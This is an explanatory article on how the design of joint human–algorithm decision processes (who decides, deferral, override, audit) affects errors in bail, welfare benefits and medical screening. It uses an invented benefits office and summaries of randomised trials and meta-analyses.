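# Decision structure: how procedure shapes outcomes when algorithms and people decide together

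## What a decision structure is

A decision structure is the arrangement of a decision process: who decides, on which cases, in what order, with what information, and with what review. The arrangement matters most where a person and an algorithm share the work, as they now do in many decisions about bail, welfare benefits, medical screening, insurance and hiring. An algorithm here is any automated system that scores, ranks, recommends or decides. That includes a large language model that reads a whole case file, but some algorithms are very simple. Kentucky's bail algorithm of 2011 to 2013 was a table of twelve yes-or-no questions, which *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reprints in full. It assigned seven points for a new charge while an older case was pending, two for prior misdemeanour convictions, and so on up to a maximum of 24.

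A decision structure is separate from the accuracy of the algorithm inside it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two structures that used the same AI outputs on the same cases, across ten datasets ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to the detection of faked videos. In the advisory structure, the algorithm advised one person, who made the final decision. In the tie-break structure, a person and the AI judged each case separately, and a second person settled it only when they disagreed. The tie-break structure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points when pooled. However, nobody ran it live. Berger and colleagues calculated its results by pairing recorded judgments from people who had worked without advice. It also needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and an agency would have to pay for that time.

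Accurate predictions can also go unused. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, mention a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool suggesting the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so its suggestions could do little for the jobseekers, however good they were. Liu and colleagues conclude that an evaluation has to cover the prediction, the final decision and the outcome together.

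Bainbridge (1983) gave an early statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, which examined process plants and flight decks. Designers there automated whatever they could, leaving people to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Skills fade without use, so the operator who takes over is out of practice just when the work demands more skill than usual. Vigilance research had already shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The operator must also judge whether the computer is doing its job well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" because the computer was installed because it does that job better than the operator.

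The half-hour limit does not carry over directly to benefits claims, because a claim, unlike a chemical reaction, can wait. The rest of the argument still applies. An agency that keeps a person in the process has designed a job for that person, and the job may be impossible to do.

### From no algorithm to no discretion

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, orders decision settings by how far they rely on an algorithm:

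1. People decide with no algorithmic information.
2. People decide, and they see the algorithm's predictions.
3. People decide, and they see predictions together with recommendations.
4. Rules based on the algorithm dictate the outcome.

Studies that find algorithms outperforming judges or doctors mostly compare the two ends of this scale, where either people or the algorithm decides alone. In high-stakes settings people usually keep the final decision, so designers often need to compare structures in the middle of the scale.

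A prediction, or score, is an estimate of how likely something is, with no advice on what to do. A recommendation is an action, and somebody has to choose the cut-off that turns the one into the other. Suppose an algorithm puts the probability that a claimant qualifies for a benefit at *p*. Let *R* be the cost of refusing someone who qualifies and *G* the cost of granting to someone who does not. Refusing this claim then costs *pR* on average, and granting it costs (1 − *p*)*G*. Granting is the cheaper action whenever

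*p* > *G* / (*G* + *R*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong grant, the cut-off is 25%. The recommendation for a claim with a score of 40% is therefore to refuse in the first case and to grant in the second. Data can improve *p*, but someone still has to decide how *R* compares with *G*.

Kentucky's legislature made such a choice in 2011, when it recommended release without money bail (a sum the defendant must post to leave jail) for every defendant who scored below 14, which covered 90% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, and calls the choice of 14 a "normative decision". Judges became more lenient after the change, although the scoring method stayed the same.

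Albright's scale measures only the degree of reliance, not the order in which the person and the algorithm judge or how their judgments are combined. Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019), in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, sort structures into full delegation to the AI, sequences in which either the person or the AI goes first, and aggregation of the two judgments. The tie-break that Berger and colleagues tested is hard to place on Albright's scale because people never see the algorithm's output, yet that output counts as something close to a vote.

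### An invented benefits office

A fictional benefits office receives 1,000 claims, of which 800 are eligible and 200 are not. These and the following figures are invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A caseworker who decides alone wrongly refuses 10% of the eligible claims and wrongly grants 20% of the ineligible ones. The algorithm alone wrongly refuses 8% and wrongly grants 15%. The last row of the table shows what happens if the office pays every claim without checking.

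| Who decides | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors | Claims paid | Claims refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker alone | 80 | 40 | 120 | 760 | 240 |
| Algorithm alone | 64 | 30 | 94 | 766 | 234 |
| Nobody (pay every claim) | 0 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 | 0 |

The two error columns count different kinds of harm. A wrongful refusal leaves an eligible person without money that the law intends for them, while a wrongful grant costs the public money. Adding the two together, as in the "all errors" column, treats them as equally bad, which few people would accept on reflection. The algorithm makes fewer errors of both kinds than the caseworker, so it does less harm however the two are weighted. But if a wrongful refusal is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful grant, the office does less harm by paying every claim than by using the algorithm (leaving aside the extra ineligible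 claims that such a policy would attract).

The person who decides faces consequences too, and these may differ from both the claimant's and the public's. In Albright's model of bail, a judge suffers public blowback when a released defendant commits a crime or misses court. A judge who detains someone needlessly faces much less, because nobody can show that the defendant would have behaved. The defendant bears that error instead. McKay describes a man in Fayette County, Kentucky, who spent 83 days in jail before trial because he could not pay $7,500, and no one can now find out whether his detention was needless.

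### Errors that nobody sees

Statisticians call it the selective labels problem when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released that defendant, so the recorded outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants, and an algorithm's accuracy on them may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest. The problem is worse when the judge acts on facts missing from the record, a case that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats in detail. Two defendants may look identical on paper, but if the judge released only the one who came to court with a sober brother and a job offer, his good behaviour is poor evidence of how the other would have behaved.

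Benefits offices have a similar problem. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, explains that SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, measures its payment errors on a monthly random sample of households that receive benefits. State auditors re-examine the files and interview the households again. They catch overpayments and underpayments, but they miss families the state wrongly turned away, who are not in the sample. Under a 2025 law, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, starting in October 2027. A state could lower its measured rate by refusing doubtful claims, including eligible ones.

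In the invented office, an audit of the caseworker's paid claims would find 40 mistakes in 760, about 5%. Among the refusals, 80 of 240 are wrong, or one in three. An office that audits only its payments chooses to miss these wrong refusals, because an auditor could also check whether a sample of refused claimants qualified. Detention decisions in bail cases can't be checked this way, because no one can know how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

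### What happens when the two disagree

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking. It covers both following a wrong suggestion and missing a problem because the system raised no alarm. It could easily arise in the invented office, because a caseworker who checked the algorithm's 766 grants would encounter a mistake only about once in every 26 files, which is close to the dull monitoring that Bainbridge described.

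The opposite failure, ignoring good advice, gets less attention and may do more damage. In the advisory structures that Berger and colleagues examined, the AI was right and the person's own judgment wrong in 21% of all cases, and people then took the AI's advice only 34% of the time. In another 13% of cases the AI was wrong and the person right, and people kept their answer 80% of the time. So people rejected correct advice and stayed wrong in about 14% of all cases, and gave up a right answer for wrong advice in about 3%. These figures come from cases where the person's own answer differed from the AI's. They exclude people such as a hurried caseworker who reads the recommendation first and never forms an answer, for whom automation bias could well be the larger danger.

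How much a pair can gain depends on whether they make mistakes on the same cases. Errors are independent when one party's mistake on a case makes the other's mistake on it no more likely. The algorithm in the office wrongly refuses 64 eligible claims. If the errors are independent, the caseworker would also refuse 10% of those, or about six. But if both tend to make mistakes on the same kind of file, such as claimants with irregular hours and missing payslips, the caseworker might refuse all 64. The error totals are 120 and 94 either way, so nobody can calculate the overlap from them.

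Real errors tend to coincide because some cases are hard for everyone. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, was wrong 53% of the time if the AI was wrong and 29% of the time if the AI was right.

Complementarity, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formally defines it, means that the person and the algorithm together have a lower error than either has alone. The pair in the office must therefore make fewer than 94 errors, the number the algorithm makes alone. A manager might well report 105 errors as a success because it improves on the caseworker, but the algorithm alone would do better. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the more the person's information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI ability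 in which complementarity is possible. A caseworker who can telephone the claimant's employer might therefore add much more than one who only reads the same form as the algorithm.

### The choices in order

Someone who designs the office's process, or has to judge it, faces nine choices. The early ones limit the later ones.

1. Who should decide at all: the caseworker, the algorithm or both. Sometimes the better course is to drop the test and pay.
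2. Which cases go to whom. Under deferral, a rule lets the algorithm decide some cases and pass the rest to people, for instance every claim with a score near the cut-off.
3. Who judges first, where both judge the same claim. A caseworker who has already seen "refuse" on the screen reads the file differently.
4. How the two judgments combine. The office might pay when either says yes, or only when both do, or call in a colleague to break ties, and each rule turns the same judgments into a different number of wrongful refusals and wrongful grants.
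5. What the algorithm hands over. It could be a score, a recommendation, or a note that the rent on the form does not match the lease. It could also be a default, an action that takes effect unless someone acts to change it.
6. Who may override the algorithm, meaning depart from its recommendation, and at what price. A Kentucky judge had only to give a reason over the phone, and Albright notes that a couple of words such as "flight risk" would do.
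7. Who reviews decisions, and when. Some US states have an experienced colleague check selected SNAP cases before any money goes out, which Chohlas-Wood calls preauthorization review. Other checks come months after payment.
8. Who can appeal. Refused claimants have a reason to complain and wrongly paid ones do not, so appeals bring to light the errors that an audit of payments misses, provided that people learn why the office refused them and can manage the paperwork.
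9. How the office tests the whole arrangement once it is running. The algorithm's accuracy on old files cannot settle this, because it leaves out what caseworkers do with the output and, if the old files are all paid claims, everyone whom the office turned away.

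## Does the person, the algorithm or the pair decide best?

An office choosing who should decide needs to measure how often a person errs alone, how often the algorithm errs alone, and how often a person errs after seeing the algorithm's advice. None of these rates can be calculated from the other two. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts and treats the three separately for this reason. An algorithm may make fewer errors than judges when each works alone, yet not improve the judges' decisions when they receive its advice.

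The comparison is fair only if all three face the same kind of case. A caseworker who handles the difficult claims will make more errors than an algorithm that handles the simple ones, even if the caseworker is the better judge. The invented benefits office could draw claims at random, run the algorithm on every one, and toss a coin for each claim to decide whether the caseworker sees the result. Auditors would then check which claimants qualified, including those who were refused.

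### How good advice gets lost

Working alone, the office's caseworkers make 120 errors in 1,000 claims and the algorithm makes 94. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on about 12 claims, only the caseworker is wrong on 108, and only the algorithm is wrong on 82. So advice can rescue at most 108 claims, and it can spoil up to 82. Let *c* be the share of the 108 on which the caseworker accepts the correct advice, and *s* the share of the 82 on which the caseworker gives up a correct answer. The number of errors the pair makes is then

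120 − 108*c* + 82*s*.

At the rates that Berger, Analytis and colleagues found in advisory structures (34% for *c* and 20% for *s*), the caseworkers would make about 100 errors with the algorithm's help, fewer than the 120 they would make alone but more than the algorithm's 94. To beat the algorithm, they would have to accept correct advice about 40% of the time without accepting more wrong advice.

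Now suppose the office buys a better algorithm that makes only 70 errors, and that the 24 errors it no longer makes were all on claims the caseworkers got right. The caseworkers were already resisting four in five of those errors, so the pair's errors fall only from 100 to about 95. If the new system also has an unfamiliar screen, and caseworkers accept its correct advice 29% of the time instead of 34%, the gain disappears.

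People sometimes have good reasons to refuse an algorithm's advice, so it would be wrong to tell them simply to accept more of it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what a judge knows into recorded facts that the algorithm also has, relevant facts that it lacks, such as expressions of remorse and gang tattoos, and noise, such as the judge's own fatigue. It makes sense to depart from the algorithm because of a relevant fact it lacks, but not because of noise, and a judge may be unable to tell which is influencing the decision. Judges may also have aims that a risk score leaves out. A sentencing judge who weighs retribution can disagree with the score without misjudging the risk.

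### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from over 100 experiments. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, corrected for small samples. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but clearly better than the person alone (*g* = 0.64). Both results match the office's figures of 120, 94 and 100.

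The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the pair outperformed both, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at spotting bad advice about it. The kind of task also mattered. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t*, a press summary from MIT, reports that pairs did best on creative work such as producing text and images, while the AI did better alone on decisions. Bail, benefits and screening are all decisions, so pairing is less promising for them.

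That was the evidence as of 2024, and most of the systems in those experiments were not generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers that barely overlapped with the earlier set. They again found that pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because in more than 90% of cases the experimenters never measured the AI alone. Much of the literature on working with language models therefore cannot show whether the person added anything.

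The 2026 figures need some caution. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The pool contains only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the authors estimate that more than 90% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. An office therefore can't assume its own result will be near the average. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but nobody assigned that arrangement at random across the studies, so something else about those experiments might explain the gains.

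Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful reading of the 2024 data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They found that the typical study among the 74 in the 2024 analysis gave participants a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on their answers. Only ten studies told participants the correct answer after each case. In those ten, the pair did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), while in studies without such feedback it did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). Neither estimate was reliably different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its output (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

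The comparison is across studies, none of which varied feedback at random, so it is suggestive at best. The mechanism makes sense, though, because a person who never learns the outcome can't learn when to trust the AI. Caseworkers in most benefits offices are in that position, since they seldom hear whether a claimant they refused was in fact eligible. An office that audits refusals could pass the findings to its caseworkers at little extra cost.

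### The case for bail algorithms

Bail has been studied more carefully than most decisions of this kind. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe in detail, made the early case for handing bail decisions to an algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past defendants and compared its risk rankings with judges' decisions. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct (mostly failure to appear in court) at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and detain low-risk defendants whose current charge was serious.

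To deal with the selective labels problem, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the court's random assignment of cases to judges of differing leniency. Strict and lenient judges therefore faced similar defendants, so the people whom a lenient judge released but a strict one would have detained showed how some of the strict judge's detainees would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved. In their simulations, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime, and it also reduced racial disparities.

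Rambachan (2024) later studied the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's where those mistakes occurred gave better results than judges alone. Replacing every decision was better only under some ways of weighing the errors.

Both analyses compare the person alone with the algorithm alone. Neither includes a judge who sees the algorithm's output and then decides, which is the arrangement courts have adopted.

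### The Dane County trial

The first randomised trial of a risk tool in a working court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a "signature bond", a promise to return to court that requires no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results from 1,891 first arrests. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the scores and the recommendation, but recorded the recommendation in every case.

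In the 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues give the counts:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Algorithm chose cash bail, judge a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Algorithm chose a signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |

The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 284 cases (just over 30%) when the judge was not given the recommendation, and in 232 cases (about 24%) when the judge was. This 5.6 percentage point rise in agreement shows that the judge paid some attention to the recommendation. But decisions shifted in both directions, towards cash bail where the algorithm advised it and away from cash bail where the algorithm advised release, so the overall share of people who got cash bail barely changed (25.2% without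 the recommendation and 25.6% with it). In about 70% of the disagreements, the algorithm had recommended the harsher option.

Agreeing with the algorithm more often helps only if the judge changes the right decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one on a signature bond. The court's records show only the first kind because of the selective labels problem.

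Random assignment gets around this. If 70 in every 100 arrestees would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, that number is about the same in both groups because cases are assigned at random. If judges without the recommendation give signature bonds to 55 of those 70, they impose needless cash bail on the other 15. If judges with it give signature bonds to 58, needless cash bail falls to 12. Nobody knows the true number, but the drop of three doesn't depend on it, because each additional well-behaved person given a signature bond is one fewer given needless bail. The trial can therefore measure the change in needless bail, though not the total.

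No group of arrestees had their bail set by the algorithm alone, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have performed. Only cases where the judge and the algorithm disagreed affect the comparison, because when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Among the 943 cases decided without the algorithm's recommendation, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the algorithm advised cash bail, and the court saw how they behaved. The court did not see this for the 89 people who got cash bail against the algorithm's advice. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results that those 89 cases could imply, which gives a range for the algorithm's performance.

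A range of possible results can be enough to compare the algorithm with the judge. The algorithm alone would have spared at most 89 people needless cash bail, but it would have imposed needless bail on everyone among the 195 who stayed out of trouble. If more than 89 of them did, the algorithm alone produces more needless bail than the judge, whatever happened in the unseen cases. Across the whole trial, about a quarter of arrestees committed a new offence. If the same rate held among the 195, more than 89 of them stayed out of trouble.

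The results favoured the judge over the algorithm alone, which would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often. The two did not differ significantly in how often they would release people who went on to offend, but the algorithm's total error rate for non-white arrestees was significantly higher than the judge's. Showing the judge the recommendation made no statistically significant difference to either error or to the two combined, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these estimates as relatively precise.

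The researchers also found that the data clearly favoured the judge over the algorithm only if needless bail was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. In the preprint, the corresponding ratio is 1.63 when the outcome is missing court and 0.35 when it is a violent crime. Below those ratios the data are inconclusive, and they did not favour the algorithm at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

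A large language model did no better. The researchers gave Llama 3, an openly available model, the same facts about each arrestee that the assessment uses and asked it to decide as a Dane County judge would. In every group of arrestees, the model imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. Current models are much stronger than Llama 3, and one that could read the police report would have more information, but nobody has tested such a model on these cases.

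Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for the kinds of cases in which showing the recommendation would reduce errors. They found only a small set, in which the assessment flagged a risk of violence and the other two scores were fairly high. Showing the recommendation only in those cases would cut the error rate by about one percentage point.

The trial covers a single county and one fairly simple tool, which limits how far its results can be generalised. The interim data include about 40% of the enrolled cases, and the researchers present the numbers as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final results. They also judge whether a decision was correct only by what the person would do on a signature bond. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for someone who would have offended either way, even though it did not prevent the offence.

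### How typical is a small effect?

In courts, algorithmic advice often has little effect on decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The most favourable evidence they cite is a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues. It linked risk tools to less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63, where a value below 1 means the outcome became less common) and somewhat less reoffending (0.85). But Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias, because a court that adopts a risk tool often changes other things in the same year. In a laboratory experiment on predicting reoffending, participants changed their prediction after seeing the algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. In Virginia, the influence of a risk tool on judges' sentencing shrank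 over time.

Frequent overrides explain part of this, but they are not always mistakes. In a mid-Atlantic city, some judges who departed from the algorithm did better than it would have. Old technology may also explain part of it. Most courts use points tables or simple regression formulas rather than the kind of model that Kleinberg and colleagues trained, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the evidence cannot show whether a better tool would change the result. Their review also relies on targeted searches and draws overwhelmingly on American studies.

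Results were more encouraging in child protection. Grimon and Mills, in *Better Together?* (2025), ran a randomised trial in a Colorado county where workers decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of reports, the workers could see an algorithm's score for the risk to the child. Children in that group later had fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The workers did not simply follow the score. Based on notes of the workers' discussions, Grimon and Mills suggest that the score let them concentrate on other details of the allegation.

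If that explanation is right, an evaluator who measured only how often workers agreed with the algorithm would have missed the benefit. In Dane County, the same measure could have suggested a benefit that wasn't there, because agreement rose without any measurable gain in accuracy. An office should measure the outcome it cares about and use agreement to help explain it.

### Reading the three baselines

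Before comparing accuracy, the office has to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other, because the ranking can depend on it. Suppose a rival vendor offers an algorithm that makes 90 wrongful refusals and 5 wrongful grants, for a total of 95 errors against the caseworkers' 120. The caseworkers wrongly refuse only 80 people, so switching to the new algorithm would add 10 wrongful refusals and prevent 35 wrongful grants. If a wrongful refusal is more than 3.5 times as bad as a wrongful grant, the caseworkers do less harm despite making more errors. The office should set this ratio before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick a ratio that favors the option it prefers.

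With the ratio fixed, each option gets a single harm score: the number of wrongful refusals times the cost of one, plus the number of wrongful grants times the cost of one. The office should also score the option of dropping the test and paying everyone, which takes no experiment, only an estimate of how many claimants are ineligible. Here are the scores for the office's original algorithm, taking a wrongful grant as one unit of harm and using the acceptance rates from earlier for the pair:

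| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Harm if a refusal is twice as bad | Harm if it is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker alone | 80 | 40 | 200 | 280 |
| Algorithm alone | 64 | 30 | 158 | 222 |
| Caseworker with advice | 67 | 33 | 167 | 234 |
| Pay every claim | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

At a ratio of two to one, the algorithm alone does the least harm. At three to one, which is above the break-even ratio of about 2.7, paying every claim does the least harm. The caseworker with advice ranks second among the three deciders at both ratios.

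The pattern of harm scores points towards different structures:

| Pattern | What to consider |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone does the least harm, and the pair falls in between | People are discarding good advice. Let the algorithm decide some cases, or combine judgments that each side makes separately. If the law requires a person to decide every case, give people feedback on how their decisions turned out. |
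| Person alone does the least harm, and the pair is no better | Stop showing the recommendation, or show it only in the kinds of case where a trial has found that it helps. |
| The pair does the least harm | Keep the advisory structure, and find out what each side contributes before changing either. |
| The pair does more harm than either alone | Withdraw the advice. People are following it when it is wrong and ignoring it when it is right. |
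| The scores are too close to separate | Choose on cost, speed and how easily a refused claimant can get an explanation. |
| Dropping the test does the least harm | Pay every claim, after checking whether this would attract many more ineligible ones. |

Scores will often be close. To distinguish 94 errors per thousand from 100 with any confidence, the office would need well over 10,000 audited claims in each group, and few offices will audit that many. Totals can also hide large differences between kinds of claim. If caseworkers make fewer errors than the algorithm on claimants with irregular hours but more on everyone else, no single row of the table will suit every claim.

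## Dividing cases between the algorithm and people

If caseworkers are better at some claims and the algorithm is better at others, the office can use deferral, letting the algorithm decide the claims it handles well and passing the rest to caseworkers. It can set up such a rule in four steps:

1. Sort past claims into types, using only facts that are available before anyone decides, such as irregular hours or a missing lease.
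2. Audit a random sample of each type, including refusals, to estimate how often the algorithm and the caseworkers each go wrong.
3. Put a price on an error and on a caseworker's review.
4. Send a type of claim to caseworkers if a review saves more than it costs.

The fourth step amounts to sending a claim to a person whenever

*c* × (*a* − *h*) > *r*.

Here *a* and *h* are the error rates of the algorithm and the caseworkers on that type of claim, *c* is the cost of an error and *r* is the cost of a review. The left side is the expected saving in error costs. If *a* is smaller than *h*, the left side is negative, and a review does harm even if it is free. When wrongful refusals and wrongful grants have different costs, the office calculates the left side for each kind of error and adds the results.

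### The office splits its claims

Suppose 700 of the invented office's 1,000 claims are clear, with steady incomes and complete documents, and 300 are unclear. The algorithm rarely makes mistakes on the clear claims, while caseworkers make careless ones. Caseworkers do better on the unclear claims because they can phone an employer or a landlord.

| Who decides | Errors on 700 clear claims | Errors on 300 unclear claims | All errors | Human reviews |
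|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide everything | 63 | 57 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Algorithm decides everything | 14 | 80 | 94 | 0 |
| Algorithm decides clear claims, caseworkers unclear ones | 14 | 57 | 71 | 300 |

On unclear claims, the algorithm errs 26.7% of the time and the caseworkers 19%, so the 300 reviews prevent 23 errors, or one for every 13 reviews. If a review costs $40, sending unclear claims to caseworkers saves money when an error costs more than about $520. On clear claims, the caseworkers would make 49 more errors than the algorithm, so sending them those claims would not be worthwhile even if reviews were free.

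The split also compares well with the advisory structure, which produced about 100 errors and needed all 1,000 reviews.

Justifying a split takes fewer audits than comparing overall totals, because the two error rates differ widely on unclear claims. Auditing roughly 470 unclear claims for each decider would usually be enough to detect the difference. But some checking is unavoidable. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats expert checking as a condition of safe automation and derives a lower bound on the human effort it requires.

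The types of case should be as narrow as the audits allow. Suppose 100 of the 300 unclear claims involve a landlord who never answers, and caseworkers err on these as often as the algorithm does. Reviewing them costs $4,000 and prevents no errors. The other 200 reviews prevent all 23 errors, at about $350 per error. A high error rate by the algorithm is therefore not enough reason to send a claim to a person, who may err just as often.

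### Estimating who is likelier to be right

An office with dozens of claim types can't audit enough claims of each type, so the usual shortcut is to rely on the algorithm's confidence scores. If the scores are well calibrated, nine in ten claims scored at 90% turn out to be eligible, and the office can read the chance of an error from the score. Suppose caseworkers err on 12% of claims whatever the type, a review costs $40 and an error costs $1,000. A review is then worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of an error by more than 4 percentage points, so the office sends caseworkers every claim where the algorithm's chance of error is above 16%.

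This shortcut is weak because it assumes that caseworkers are equally good at every type of claim. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) drop this assumption in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They show that when all errors are equally bad and asking the expert is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the algorithm to be right about the case. Adding a cost for asking gives the inequality above.

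A designer could build this rule from two separate models, one that predicts the right answer and one that predicts whether the expert will find it. Mozannar and Sontag show how that can fail. In their example, the expert judges the larger of two groups perfectly, and the algorithm can only separate cases with a straight line. If the algorithm trains on everybody, it fits a compromise between the groups and does badly on both. It would do better to train only on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

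Their solution is to train the two parts together. The model can give one extra answer, "defer", and during training it gets credit for that answer on cases that the expert judged correctly. This requires both the expert's decision and the correct answer for each past case. Some of their tests used simulated experts, so those tests are better evidence for the method than for its value in an office. A later paper, *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), points out that training with this early approach may fail to find a perfect division of cases even when the model is capable of one. The paper also covers choosing among several experts, which would suit an office with separate specialists in self-employment and housing costs.

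Hospitals often can't retrain the diagnostic software they buy. CoDoC, developed by researchers mostly from Google and DeepMind, leaves the software unchanged and learns only when to defer to a clinician. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) start with past cases for which they know the software's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. At each score, they estimate whether the clinician's opinion gives better results than the software's, given a chosen trade-off between missed disease and false alarms. They smooth these estimates because a small set of records may contain very few sick patients at any one score. CoDoC then defers at the scores where the clinician does better. A simpler search for the best cut-offs worked about as well when data were plentiful,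 but CoDoC did better with fewer than 1,000 cases.

In British breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle a disagreement. Dvijotham and colleagues calculated that if CoDoC passed only some cases to this process, screening would find as many cancers and recalls for further tests would fall from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. The average number of human readings per case would fall from 2.1 to 0.7.

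Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays from Bangladesh for tuberculosis, and it improved on three of them. To find out whether any rule based on confidence could have helped the other two, which were the most accurate, they trained the deferral model on the same cases they tested it on. Even with this advantage, it brought almost no improvement. An office can run the same check on its own records before it pays for a deferral system.

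### When people see only the hard cases

The office's total of 71 errors is based on the assumption that caseworkers judge unclear claims as well when they see only those as they did when clear claims were mixed in. Mozannar and Sontag make the same assumption in their mathematics by treating the expert's accuracy on a given case as fixed. Dvijotham and colleagues took clinicians' opinions from existing records, so they couldn't test the assumption either. The table below shows how much the result depends on it.

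| Caseworkers' error rate on unclear claims after the split | Errors on unclear claims | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 45 | 59 |
| 19% (no change) | 57 | 71 |
| 23% | 69 | 83 |
| 26.7% | 80 | 94 |

At an error rate of 26.7%, the caseworkers are no more accurate than the algorithm, and the office has paid for 300 reviews that do not reduce errors.

The rate could rise or fall. With 300 claims to review instead of 1,000, caseworkers could spend three times as long on each. But reviewing only difficult claims all day is tiring, and caseworkers may gradually forget what an ordinary claim looks like. The office can test this by giving some caseworkers only unclear claims for a few months while others keep the usual mixture, then auditing the unclear claims in both groups.

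### Evidence from breast screening

The strongest field evidence on dividing cases comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The software never cleared a woman by itself, so MASAI tested a way to divide radiologists' time, not full automation.

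In a trial described in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

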